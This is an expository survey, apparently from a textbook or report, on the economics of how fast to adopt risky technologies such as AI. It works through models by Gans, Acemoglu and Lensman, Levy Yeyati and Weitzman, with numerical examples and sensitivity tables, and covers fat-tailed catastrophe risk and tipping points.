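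Gans finds that mitigation is a substitute for learning by use and a complement to laboratory learning. Finding out about a harm helps people avoid a loss, and mitigation makes that loss smaller. Suppose a remedy cuts d from 4 to 3, with μ = 0.2. If adopters can quit, the remedy lowers the value of the evidence from each unit of use from 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54 to 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36, so the planner has less reason to adopt in order to learn.

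When a perfect laboratory test is available and adoption cannot be reversed, the same 0.54 is the value of the option to wait for the result, which adoption destroys. This exceeds the immediate gain of 0.2, so the planner waits. The remedy lowers the option's value to 0.36 and raises the immediate gain to 0.4, so the planner adopts at once. Mitigation weakens the motive for learning in both cases, but that motive favours adoption when evidence comes from use and delay when it comes from tests.

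Gans concludes that mitigation lowers adoption when people learn about the harm by using the technology and can stop using it. This does not follow from the model, because a remedy also makes first-period use less dangerous. In the example, the part of the value that comes from learning falls, but the total value of a unit of adoption rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76, and the highest believed probability of harm at which adoption is worthwhile rises from 0.39 to 0.49.

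### How much a small trial reveals

The case for accelerating depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of finding the harm rises in proportion to use. Older work on land development made a very different assumption. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and A. M. Freeman, in a paper of the same year, showed that if the effects of development can be learned only by developing, it is best to develop at least a small part of the land now. Freeman assumed that developing any amount, however small, reveals all the effects, so the planner chooses between developing all the land and developing as little as possible.

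Under Freeman's assumption, a tiny trial in the running example loses almost nothing and is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With no exit, that is far better than the 0.43 from letting 69% of the economy adopt. Even with free exit, the pessimist at μ = 0.3 gets 0.63 from a tiny trial and only 0.43 from full adoption. The optimist with free exit still adopts fully, because they expect a net benefit from use in the meantime.

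Most technologies probably lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose the chance of revealing the harm is 1 − (1 − x)^10, where x is the share of the economy using the technology, so that use by 10% of the economy has a 65% chance of revealing it. With no exit and μ = 0.2, the best first-period share falls from 69% to 25%, and its value rises to 0.61. Gans's argument for speed depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of discovery is strictly proportional to use, so a modeller should report how the recommendation changes with the shape of this curve.

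Guerreiro and colleagues model a regulator choosing between releasing an AI system at once and testing it on a limited group first, with the option to withdraw it afterwards. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI, wait, or pay for a pilot in which it learns to use the technology without fully committing to it. The pilot is valuable only because it changes the company's options when it later decides whether to deploy. But a company designs its pilot to learn about its own costs and profits, so a successful pilot is little evidence about harm to anyone else.

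In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) himself gives practical advice that favours small trials. He calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for reforms that make adoption easier to reverse. This advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with a model in which a 10% trial has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm.

One objection to small trials is that some effects appear only at scale. Attanasi and Montesano point out that we learn little from felling a few trees about whether clearing the forest would wipe out a species, and that a deeper well is more likely to show whether there is oil. Similarly, workers displaced by a trial in one town can look for jobs in the next, which would be harder if every town had adopted the technology. So a small trial may be enough to find faults in the product itself, but detecting effects on whole markets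 may require much wider use.

Wide use also requires people to adopt the technology, but each would rather learn from the others' experience. Laiho and colleagues find that people deciding individually adopt later and more cautiously than a planner would want, because they ignore the value of their experience to everyone else. Gans expects countries to wait for each other's results in the same way. In both cases, those deciding share the full risk. If adopters can push part of the harm onto other people, they also have a reason to move too fast, which counteracts their incentive to wait.

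### Harm that stays hidden

A technology can also do damage for a long time before anyone notices. Suppose that even under full adoption, only half of harmful technologies show their harm by the end of the first period. With free exit, the highest believed probability of harm at which full adoption is worthwhile then falls from 0.39 to 0.30. If no harmful technologies show their harm by then, this threshold returns to 0.25, and learning gives no reason to adopt faster.

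With no exit and μ = 0.2, slower discovery raises the best first-period share from 69% to 87%, because holding part of the economy back is useful only if evidence arrives in time to protect it. It would be a mistake to conclude that a harm is less of a concern when it is hard to see, because this result holds μ and d fixed. Hidden harm often accumulates, so d should be larger, and a planner with no way of detecting a harm has little basis for a low μ.

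Free exit is also less useful if the damage continues after people stop using the technology. Gans's "reversible" case means that they can quit, not that they can repair the damage. At μ = 0.3, full adoption was worth 0.43 because everyone could quit when the harm appeared. If use in the first period still causes damage of 4 in the second period after everyone quits, that subtracts 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.08 and leaves −0.65.

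Some harms appear only after a technology has been used both widely and for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo model learning from scale and time together, without assuming that the two kinds of evidence are independent. Years of experience with a small version and a month with a large one may both miss a side effect that only years with the large version would reveal. New evidence can also change how earlier trials should be interpreted. Laiho and colleagues cite work by Matti Liski and François Salanié on a stock that triggers a catastrophe when it reaches an unknown level, with a random delay before the catastrophe begins. The planner may therefore have already passed the trigger while nothing seems wrong.

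The usual response is to monitor more closely for harm as use expands. Gans proposes continual research to identify consequences as soon as they appear, which raises the chance of discovery at any level of adoption. But monitoring helps only if someone can still act on the result, and Gans also notes that social media is now so widespread that concern about its effect on children's mental health has no simple regulatory solution.

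### When one trial is enough to cause the disaster

In the calculations so far, damage is proportional to use, so a small trial does little harm. Suppose instead that even the smallest trial of a harmful technology causes a one-off loss of D. At μ = 0.2, a trial that reveals everything is worth 0.72 before this loss is counted. It is therefore worse than never using the technology once D exceeds 0.72/0.2 = 3.6, which is less than one period's damage from full adoption.

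*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard. *State hazard* comes from keeping an AI model in use, so it builds up every month. *Step hazard* comes from training a more capable model before anyone knows how it will behave, so it builds up with each gain in capability. Short trials limit state hazard. If it is 1% a month, a year of use carries about an 11% chance of catastrophe, while a one-month trial carries only about 1%. Short trials do not limit step hazard, because the danger comes from building the model. Laboratory learning does not avoid step hazard either if someone has to build the dangerous model before testing it.

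Developers can still move in smaller steps, which gives them more chances to study the latest model and decide not to build the next. If step hazard depends only on the total gain in capability, smaller steps do not reduce the danger of reaching a given level. They are useful to the extent that developers can learn about each model from the one before it. If the dangerous property appears suddenly, developers may find no warning in earlier models, and the planner has to decide using μ and D, without evidence from a trial.

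## Setting the pace of adoption across an economy

In a two-period model, a planner can choose how much of the economy adopts now and how much later, but not whether the rollout takes five years or fifty. Acemoglu and Lensman use continuous time, so each sector can adopt on its own date. In their calibration for AI, the best rollout takes four to six decades, and the faster-improving version of the technology should take longer to reach every sector.

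### The planner's problem

Each sector produces O a year with the old, safer technology or N with the new, damaging one. Output grows at rate g_O with the old technology and at a higher rate, g_N, with the new. In the full model, the new technology can suit some sectors better than others, but the main results assume that all sectors are equally productive.

A "disaster" in this model is the moment when the technology's harmful uses appear. The planner initially believes with probability μ that there will be one. If so, it arrives at a hazard rate λ, so the chance of it striking next year is the same however long nothing has happened. Bayes' rule then gives the belief after t quiet years as

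μ(t) = μe^(−λt) / [μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ].

Once the disaster strikes, any sector using the new technology suffers damage of d × N a year, where d differs between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that d is at least 1, so every sector that can return to the old technology does so. Each sector has a probability η of being unable to return.

The planner maximises expected output minus damage, discounted at ρ. The planner is risk-neutral (γ = 0), so the Ramsey rule reduces to r = ρ.

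### When a sector should switch

Using the new technology for another year gains a sector N − O. It also exposes the sector to a probability of about μλη that the disaster arrives that year and the sector cannot leave. A stuck sector loses the output of the old technology forever. Because that output grows at g_O and the planner discounts at ρ, its present value is O/(ρ − g_O). The sector also suffers a net loss of (d − 1)N a year, which grows at g_N and has a present value of (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N). The sector should therefore switch once

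N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

This is the same comparison between adopting now and waiting as in the running example. The rule does not include beliefs in later years, because a sector that waits can decide again next year.

Solving for d gives the highest damage at which a sector should adopt:

d* = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − O/N)/(μλη) − (O/N)/(ρ − g_O)].

As years pass without damage, μ falls and N grows relative to O, so d* rises and sectors with larger potential damage also adopt the technology. A modeller can check a program that solves this model by setting μ or η to zero and confirming that every sector adopts as soon as N exceeds O.

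### The calibration

Acemoglu and Lensman set ρ at 4% and g_O at 2%, in line with growth in rich countries. The two technologies start out equally productive. If there is going to be a disaster, it takes 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05), and half the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it (η = 0.5). Damage varies uniformly across sectors, from one to five times output.

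The initial belief of 20% comes from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled this figure because they also count lesser harms. The survey provides no basis for doubling rather than using some other multiple, and its questions did not cover the kind of disaster in the model.

For g_N they draw on a 2023 McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation could add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to American growth. They use 2.6% and 3.8%. The formula for d* gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened:

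| Year | Belief in a disaster | Share of sectors, new technology grows at 2.6% | Share of sectors, new technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption begins in year 9 with the faster technology and in year 18 with the slower one. The two adoption paths cross near year 22. The slower technology reaches every sector in year 43 and the faster one in year 59. Acemoglu and Lensman round these to about 40 and almost 60 years.

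### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

A sector with damage of three times output shows where the difference comes from. In year 40, with the old technology's output set to 1, the planner compares:

| | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the new technology | 1.27 | 2.05 |
| Gain from using it for a year | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| Loss if the sector is stuck after a disaster | 232 | 2,104 |
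| Chance of that happening this year | 0.082% | 0.082% |
| Expected loss | 0.19 | 1.72 |
| Decision | Adopt | Wait |

The faster technology brings a gain almost four times as large, but being stuck with it is nine times as costly.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this result. First, damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster technology does more harm in every later year. Second, a short delay matters less when growth is close to the discount rate, because more of the technology's value then lies in the distant future. The first ten years account for 13% of the new technology's discounted output at 2.6% growth but only 2% at 3.8%. Delaying the faster technology by a year still loses more in absolute terms, but the loss is small relative to what a disaster could destroy.

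Both reasons depend on the gap between ρ and g_N. When ρ is 4%, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 71, and one that grows at 3.8% has a present value of 500. As growth approaches 4%, the present value rises without limit and the best level of adoption falls towards zero.

With only two growth rates in the calibration, it is easy to conclude that faster growth always delays adoption. The formula gives a different pattern over a wider range:

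| Growth of the new technology | First sectors adopt | Last sectors adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | Year 31 | Year 55 |
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| 3.0% | Year 13 | Year 41 |
| 3.4% | Year 11 | Year 44 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 59 |
| 3.99% | Year 8 | Year 113 |

At growth rates up to about 3%, faster growth in the new technology brings full adoption sooner, because a technology that barely outperforms the old one is not worth much risk. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Lensman's general result. They prove that faster growth lowers adoption after some date, and that this date comes earlier the faster the technology grows.

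*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also finds that rapid progress alone is not a reason for a company to commit to AI now. A company that adopts early may be left with an outdated system if that system cannot absorb later improvements. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, a sector that adopts receives every later improvement automatically, and rapid progress is a reason to wait only because the potential damage grows too.

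### Why adoption speeds up

In both calibrated cases the path is convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and accelerates. With the slower technology, 26% of sectors adopt between years 20 and 30, and another 49% in the following decade. Adoption accelerates even though the belief falls by less each year.

The damage the planner will risk, d*, is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so halving the belief roughly doubles it, whether the belief falls from 8% to 4% or from 2% to 1%. With a prior of 20%, 1/μ equals 1 + 4e^(0.05t), which grows by nearly 5% a year once the belief is low. Because sectors are spread evenly by damage, each year's rise in d* brings in more sectors than the previous year's.

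Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the adoption path is convex whenever the new technology's growth advantage is below a certain bound. This bound rises without limit over time, so adoption must eventually accelerate if some sectors have yet to adopt the technology. The proposition in their 2023 working paper states the inequality backwards, but the proof uses the correct one.

Whether the adoption path is convex also depends on how sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in their *Online Appendix*, consider sectors that face the same damage but gain different amounts from the technology. The productivity a sector needs before it should adopt then falls roughly in line with the belief μ, which drops fastest in the early years. Learning therefore favours a path that starts quickly and slows down. They prove this only when the technologies grow at equal rates and μ is already fairly low.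 To judge whether to expect a slow start, a regulator needs to know whether sectors differ more in potential harm or in potential benefit.

### Small damages and fixed damages

If d is below 1, the new technology produces more than it destroys even after a disaster. If d is 0.5, for example, a stuck sector has a net output of 0.5 × N, which is worse than the old technology only until N reaches twice O. Starting from equal productivity, that takes 116 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% and 39 years if it grows at 3.8%. These sectors should therefore adopt sooner when the new technology improves faster, because a stuck sector is worse off for less time.

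Some delay can still be worthwhile for them, because it avoids the temporary loss. Uncertainty about the size of the damage also lengthens the delay. Acemoglu and Lensman note that any chance of large damage justifies waiting longer, even when the expected damage is small.

The result also reverses if damage is large but does not grow with the technology. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman fix each sector's damage at between one and five times its initial output. The technology's benefits eventually exceed this damage, so it becomes worth using even after a disaster. The last sectors then adopt after about 21 years at 2.6% growth and 10 years at 3.8%.

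Damage from the misuse of AI could plausibly grow with capability, but some harms have a ceiling. Unemployment, for example, cannot exceed the whole workforce. Defences may also improve as the technology does, which would reduce d over time. A modeller who uses proportional damage should therefore say which harm they assume will grow, and for how long.

### Which assumptions the timetable depends on

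The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the year in which the last sectors adopt.

| Change | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 59 |
| Initial belief of 10% instead of 20% | 32 | 46 |
| A quarter of sectors stuck instead of half | 34 | 47 |
| A disaster takes 10 years on average instead of 20 | 32 | 39 |
| The new technology starts out 50% more productive | 29 | 56 |
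| Discount rate of 5% instead of 4% | 36 | 32 |
| Damage does not grow with the technology | 21 | 10 |

The case for gradual adoption still holds under all these changes, but the dates shift. The figure of forty to sixty years illustrates how the model works and is a poor guide to how long a real rollout should take. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

The third change, a disaster that would arrive sooner, leads to earlier full adoption. This may seem counterintuitive, but if harm would usually appear within ten years, thirty years without harm are strong evidence that the technology is safe.

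The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, since otherwise the value of future output is infinite. With a discount rate of 4% and the old technology growing at 2%, the new technology can add less than two percentage points to growth. The model therefore can't accommodate the top of McKinsey's range, which would add 3.6 points, or some economists' forecasts of 10% growth from AI. The planner also couldn't use the pure time preference of either Stern (0.1%) or Nordhaus (1.5%) as the discount rate, because the old technology already grows faster than both.

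Raising the discount rate ρ from 4% to 5% also reverses the calibration's result that faster progress calls for slower adoption. At 5%, the faster technology reaches all sectors four years before the slower one. This is because the discount rate is no longer close to the 3.8% growth rate, so the present value of a growing loss that starts at 1 a year falls from 500 to 83. Anyone who uses this model to argue that faster progress calls for slower adoption should report ρ − g_N beside the conclusion.

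A risk-neutral planner cares only about total output minus total damage, so each sector's decision is independent of the others. Such a planner may adopt the technology in every sector even though a disaster would then be ruinous. With the slower technology, a disaster in year 43 would leave half the sectors stuck with average damage of three times their output, and total damage would be about 1.7 times the economy's total output.

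A planner who values consumption using the c^(−γ) formula with γ of 1 or more could not accept any positive probability of that outcome, because welfare losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The planner would therefore stop well short of full adoption. For small disasters, however, curvature weakens the result about fast growth. With γ = 1, losing 1% of consumption reduces welfare by the same amount in a rich year as in a poor one. If damage stays at a constant share of consumption, the planner therefore discounts the lost welfare at ρ alone, and a faster technology no longer makes the same percentage loss reduce welfare more. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion could greatly change the balance between growth and disaster, but they leave it out of the model.

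**Learning without adoption.** In the model, the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Nobody uses the slower technology for the first 18 years, yet the planner's belief falls from 20% to 9% because nothing has gone wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse before adoption is widespread. Gans's objection applies to harms that only real use would reveal.

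Much of the timetable depends on this assumption. If the belief stayed at 20%, the planner would never use the new technology in more than 70% of sectors at 2.6% growth, or 10% at 3.8%, however large its advantage became. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not any sector has adopted it, so the planner loses output by waiting but no knowledge. If improvement depended on use, waiting would slow the growth of both the technology's benefits and its potential damage, and the formula for d* would no longer hold.

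### When speed itself does the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adopts the new technology slowly because it might be harmful. If the planner knew it was safe, every sector would switch as soon as the new technology was better. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, gives a reason to go slowly even without this uncertainty. In his model, AI eventually automates the same share of jobs whatever the pace, but people who lose their jobs may leave the labour force for good if too many lose them at once.

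Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with speed κ. The share of eventual automation that has already taken place, a, grows by κa(1 − a) per year, which is fastest when a = 1/2. In the main example, AI eventually automates 35% of jobs, so it displaces at most 0.35 × κ/4 of all workers per year. Displaced workers retrain at a limited rate, and more of them give up permanently when the queue for retraining is longer or the wages after it are lower.

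| | Slow adoption (κ = 0.15) | Fast adoption (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of the eventual automation | 29 years | 4 years |
| Peak displacement, share of workers a year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Final labour force participation, relative to a starting level of 100% | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Final wage in non-routine jobs, relative to the start | 79.6% | 84.6% |

Wages end up higher after fast adoption because fewer people are left to compete for the remaining jobs. A government that judged the transition by the wages of people still working would therefore prefer fast adoption, even though it drives more people out of work.

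In Levy Yeyati's model, the best adoption speed is κ = 0.36, at which adoption takes about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The market speed is 0.90, which takes about five years. Firms adopt too fast because they ignore how their own layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. More retraining capacity raises the best speed, so Levy Yeyati recommends building it before displacement peaks and then letting adoption accelerate.

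The gap between the two speeds is much less certain than the mechanism. The market speed of 0.90 is an illustration, not an estimate, and is above the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that Levy Yeyati gives for speeds fitted to surveys of AI adoption. The best speed of 0.36 is inside that range, so the market might already be close to it. His proof that the best speed is below the market's also assumes that the social cost of permanent exit exceeds a threshold. In the example, he sets this cost at five times that of unemployment. He proposes to calibrate it to the "observed" gap between the market speed and the best one, but nobody can observe the best speed without already knowing the cost.

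The main version of the model also leaves out two things that would help displaced workers. The first is the extra demand for their labour as AI raises output. Levy Yeyati says this omission makes his case for intervention an upper bound. The second is new kinds of work. When he adds these in an extension, the best speed of adoption rises.

The two models imply different policies. A pause gives Acemoglu and Lensman's planner time to see whether a disaster occurs. In Levy Yeyati's model, a pause followed by equally rapid adoption would only postpone the queue, unless the government used the time to expand retraining. A planner who accepts both arguments must also check how many sectors switch in the busiest year, because Acemoglu and Lensman's path is fastest near the end. With the slower technology, nearly 8% of sectors switch in the last full year. If switching automated 35% of the jobs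 in each sector, it would displace about 2.7% of workers. That is slightly less than the peak of 3.2% at Levy Yeyati's best speed, so in these examples the rollout that gives the planner time to learn is also slow enough for retraining.

That margin could disappear in an older workforce. In a follow-up, *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati assumes that older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up. Fast adoption and an ageing workforce then together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, so a pace that suits a country with a young workforce may be too fast for one with an older workforce and the same retraining system.

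## Handling extreme damages when data are scarce

In the running example, a harmful technology always causes damage of 4. Acemoglu and Lensman let damage vary between sectors but cap it at five times output. For a new technology, nobody knows where to put the cap, and the planner's decision can depend on it.

### Why the average depends on outcomes nobody has seen

Suppose a harmful technology causes damage of 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and damage of 202 in the remaining case. The average damage is still 4, but about half of it comes from the one extreme case. An analyst who studies 50 comparable harmful technologies has about a 60% chance of finding no such case, and would then estimate the average damage d as 2. If the analyst's belief that the technology is harmful is μ = 0.3, adoption would seem to gain 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 a period, when on average it loses 0.2.

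The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely by this definition. He attributes around half of the expected welfare loss from climate change, or even more, to the tail of the distribution.

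The tail matters more when outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. Human height has a thin tail because extreme heights become rarer very quickly. Earthquakes, however, have a fat tail. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* describes Japan's 2011 earthquake as six times larger than any measured there before. If earthquakes varied as little as people's heights, one that large would have been like meeting a woman 20 feet tall.

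### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that scarce data make a planner's belief fat-tailed even if the underlying risk has a thin tail. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption after damage, with today's consumption set to 1. Under the c^(−γ) formula, an extra unit of future consumption is worth e^(−γY). The amount a planner would give up today for one certain unit in the future is therefore β times the average of e^(−γY). If Y follows a normal curve with a known mean m and a known spread s, that average is

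e^(−γm + γ²s²/2),

which is finite however large s is.

The planner must estimate the spread, s, from a limited number of observations. Bayes' rule gives every possible spread some weight, and averaging normal curves with different spreads produces a curve with fatter tails, the Student-t distribution. After ten observations, a fall of five times the estimated spread has a probability of about 1 in 3,700. If the planner knew the spread, the probability would be 1 in 3.5 million.

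As the fall in Y gets larger, its probability shrinks only as a power of its size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential growth eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite for any finite amount of data. If γ is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is infinite too.

A simplified example with γ = 2 shows how this happens. Suppose consumption has a 1% chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, and a 1%/j⁴ chance of falling to 1/10ʲ of today's level for each whole number j above 1.

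| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra unit | Contribution to the average | Total if the modeller stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 10,000 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 1 million | 123 | 131 |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 100 million | 3,906 | 4,037 |

On a normal curve with the same 1% in the first row, the second row would add less than 0.02 and the rest almost nothing, so a modeller could cut off the tail after the first row and lose very little. With the fat tail, the result depends on where the modeller cuts it off.

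Weitzman applied this to the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 studies, he found a 5% chance that the warming would exceed 7°C. After allowing for effects such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". Later evidence has narrowed the range, and in 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, excluding most permafrost effects. The urgency of Weitzman's climate example depends on these figures, although the theorem does not.

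### Cutting off the tail

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which people die. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life, the sum people would pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Let v be that value as a multiple of consumption per head. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + v), and the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of ruin is

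qv/(1 + qv).

Weitzman reports the result for q = 0.5% and v = 1,000. The other rows follow from the same equations.

| v | Lowest consumption the model allows | Share worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

A v of about 100 fits studies of how individuals value their own lives. Weitzman thinks the figure for a whole civilisation should be much higher, but nobody knows how to measure it. For any given v, enough data would eventually show the planner that consumption near the floor is too unlikely to matter. But however much data the planner has, a high enough v would make the risk of such low consumption decisive again.

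Weitzman concluded that the dispute over discounting may be secondary to the dispute over catastrophe, but both matter in his own formula. If the ruin is 200 years away and the planner gives up consumption today, qv becomes qv × e^(−200ρ). With v = 1,000, the planner should give up 80% of consumption at Stern's ρ of 0.1%, but only 20% at Nordhaus's 1.5%. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) tested the question in a climate-economy model with fat-tailed inputs and also found that both matter. Welfare estimates depend strongly on the tail, but time preference still makes a difference under some plausible assumptions.

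Modellers can also exclude catastrophe without noticing, through the formula that converts warming into damage. If the formula gives no catastrophic loss at any plausible temperature, the model can't produce one, however fat the tail of the probability distribution for warming. Many climate models multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming in degrees. If a is set so that 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 2%, then 10°C reduces it by 18% and 20°C by 48%. Weitzman believes that warming of 10°C to 20°C would effectively destroy the planet as we know it, yet in this model people would still have about half their consumption at 20°C. He prefers to multiply by e^(−aT²), but if 3°C still reduces consumption by 2%, the loss at 20°C rises only to 59%.

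### The replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2010), in a draft of a paper he published the following year, objected that the theorem holds only if the planner's belief has a fat tail and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A planner who accepts the second condition would give up nearly everything to remove even a one-in-a-trillion chance of zero consumption. Nobody makes that kind of sacrifice to prevent an asteroid impact, and few people think they should.

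With a finite v, the formula justifies different sacrifices for catastrophes with different probabilities. Weitzman compared his 1% chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries with the risk of an asteroid impact of a size that occurs once in a hundred million years. He put the ratio of the probabilities at roughly 10,000, though his figures imply 5,000. At v = 1,000, the formula justifies giving up 0.2% of consumption to avoid the asteroid risk and 91% to avoid the climate risk. The theorem does not require large sacrifices to avoid every imaginable disaster, but only because v is finite and the probabilities differ. Both v and the probabilities therefore need to be defended.

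Pindyck replied in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to be unlimited. Once a modeller limits it, expected losses are finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed belief can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Suppose one planner fears a 0.1% chance of ruin, while another fears a 20% chance that consumption halves and rules out anything worse. With γ = 2 and v = 100, the first should give up 9% of consumption to remove the risk and the second 17%. The first should give up more than the second only if v is above 200. Moderately bad outcomes can therefore justify strong action without a fat tail if they are likely enough.

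Another way to limit the loss is to count deaths directly. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) cites Antony Millner's (2013) work on welfare measures that include deaths as well as lost consumption. Nobody could live on a ten-thousandth of today's consumption, so the bottom rows of a table like the one above in effect describe deaths, and putting a finite value on each life makes the total loss finite. Martin and Pindyck put the value of a statistical life at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption. At six times, avoiding a given probability of death is worth at least as much as avoiding a percentage fall in consumption five times as large. It is still an open question whether the end of a civilisation is worse than the sum of the deaths in it.

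Weitzman anticipated these replies. He accepted that a modeller can always remove the infinity, but argued that doing so leaves a very large number whose size depends on an arbitrary limit. He answered Nordhaus separately in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

The debate between Weitzman and Nordhaus does not justify treating the expected loss as infinite, or a general rule that fat tails override cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus concluded that tail events need careful analysis but that no universal rule settles when the usual methods apply. Weitzman's point about the burden of proof still holds. A modeller who leaves out the tail has to show that including it would not change the result, by moving the cutoff and reporting what happens. If the recommended spending doubles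 each time the cutoff moves, the recommendation depends mainly on the choice of cutoff.

### Why catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Weitzman lists several other possible catastrophes, including pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems. If guarding against each one justified giving up 83% of consumption, society could not afford to guard against two. Martin and Pindyck show that the problem arises even with much smaller sums.

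In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later).

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
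| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes alone, so preventing either one at a cost of 35% passes a cost-benefit test. But preventing both is worse than preventing only one. Society would pay at most 60% to prevent both, and once it has paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs. The first payment leaves people poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts them more.

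The second catastrophe also raises the value of preventing the first. Without the second, society would pay 33% to prevent the first, not 40%. The second threat makes people poorer in the future, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them then. An analyst who considers only one danger at a time can therefore undervalue prevention and still recommend too many projects in total.

In general, a planner has to compare every possible combination of projects, because choosing them one at a time from the most valuable down can give the wrong answer. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the first of three projects costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. The other two cost a fifth each and are worth three-eighths each. If society could pay for only one project, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to pay for the other two and not try to avert the first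 catastrophe.

Small projects also can't be judged separately if there are enough of them. Suppose society faces many small catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. With γ = 2 it should prevent 17 of them, and with γ = 4 only 6. Each project can be judged separately only when γ = 1.

Martin and Pindyck also try the method on seven real dangers, using rough figures they call speculative. For climate, they assume a catastrophe that has a 0.4% chance of occurring each year, cuts consumption by 20% on average and costs 4% of consumption to prevent. At a curvature of γ = 2, society should prevent a severe pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not the climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At γ = 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A higher γ favours preventing rare, severe events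 over frequent, milder ones. The results also depend on treating each cost as a permanent tax on consumption. If prevention and catastrophes both slowed growth instead, the usual test would work for each project separately.

### How tipping points change the carbon price

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly and cannot easily return. In climate models, tipping points affect the best carbon price, which equals the expected damage from one more ton of emissions.

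Suppose ordinary damage comes to $50 a ton, another billion tons would raise the probability of tipping by 0.01 percentage points, and tipping would cost $200 trillion in today's value. The extra expected loss is $20 billion, or $20 a ton, so the price should be $70. The $20 depends on how much another ton changes the probability of tipping, not on the probability itself. If tipping were already certain, the $20 would disappear, no matter how much tipping would cost.

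Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's 2014 model adds a planner who does not know which temperature triggers tipping but learns to rule out some possibilities each time the temperature rises without triggering it. The danger of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C and raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time. Yongyang Cai and Thomas Lontzek (2019) combine climate tipping with random shocks to economic growth. The optimal carbon price in their model varies widely with the state of the economy and the climate, so a government that fixed a single price path decades ahead would usually have the wrong price.

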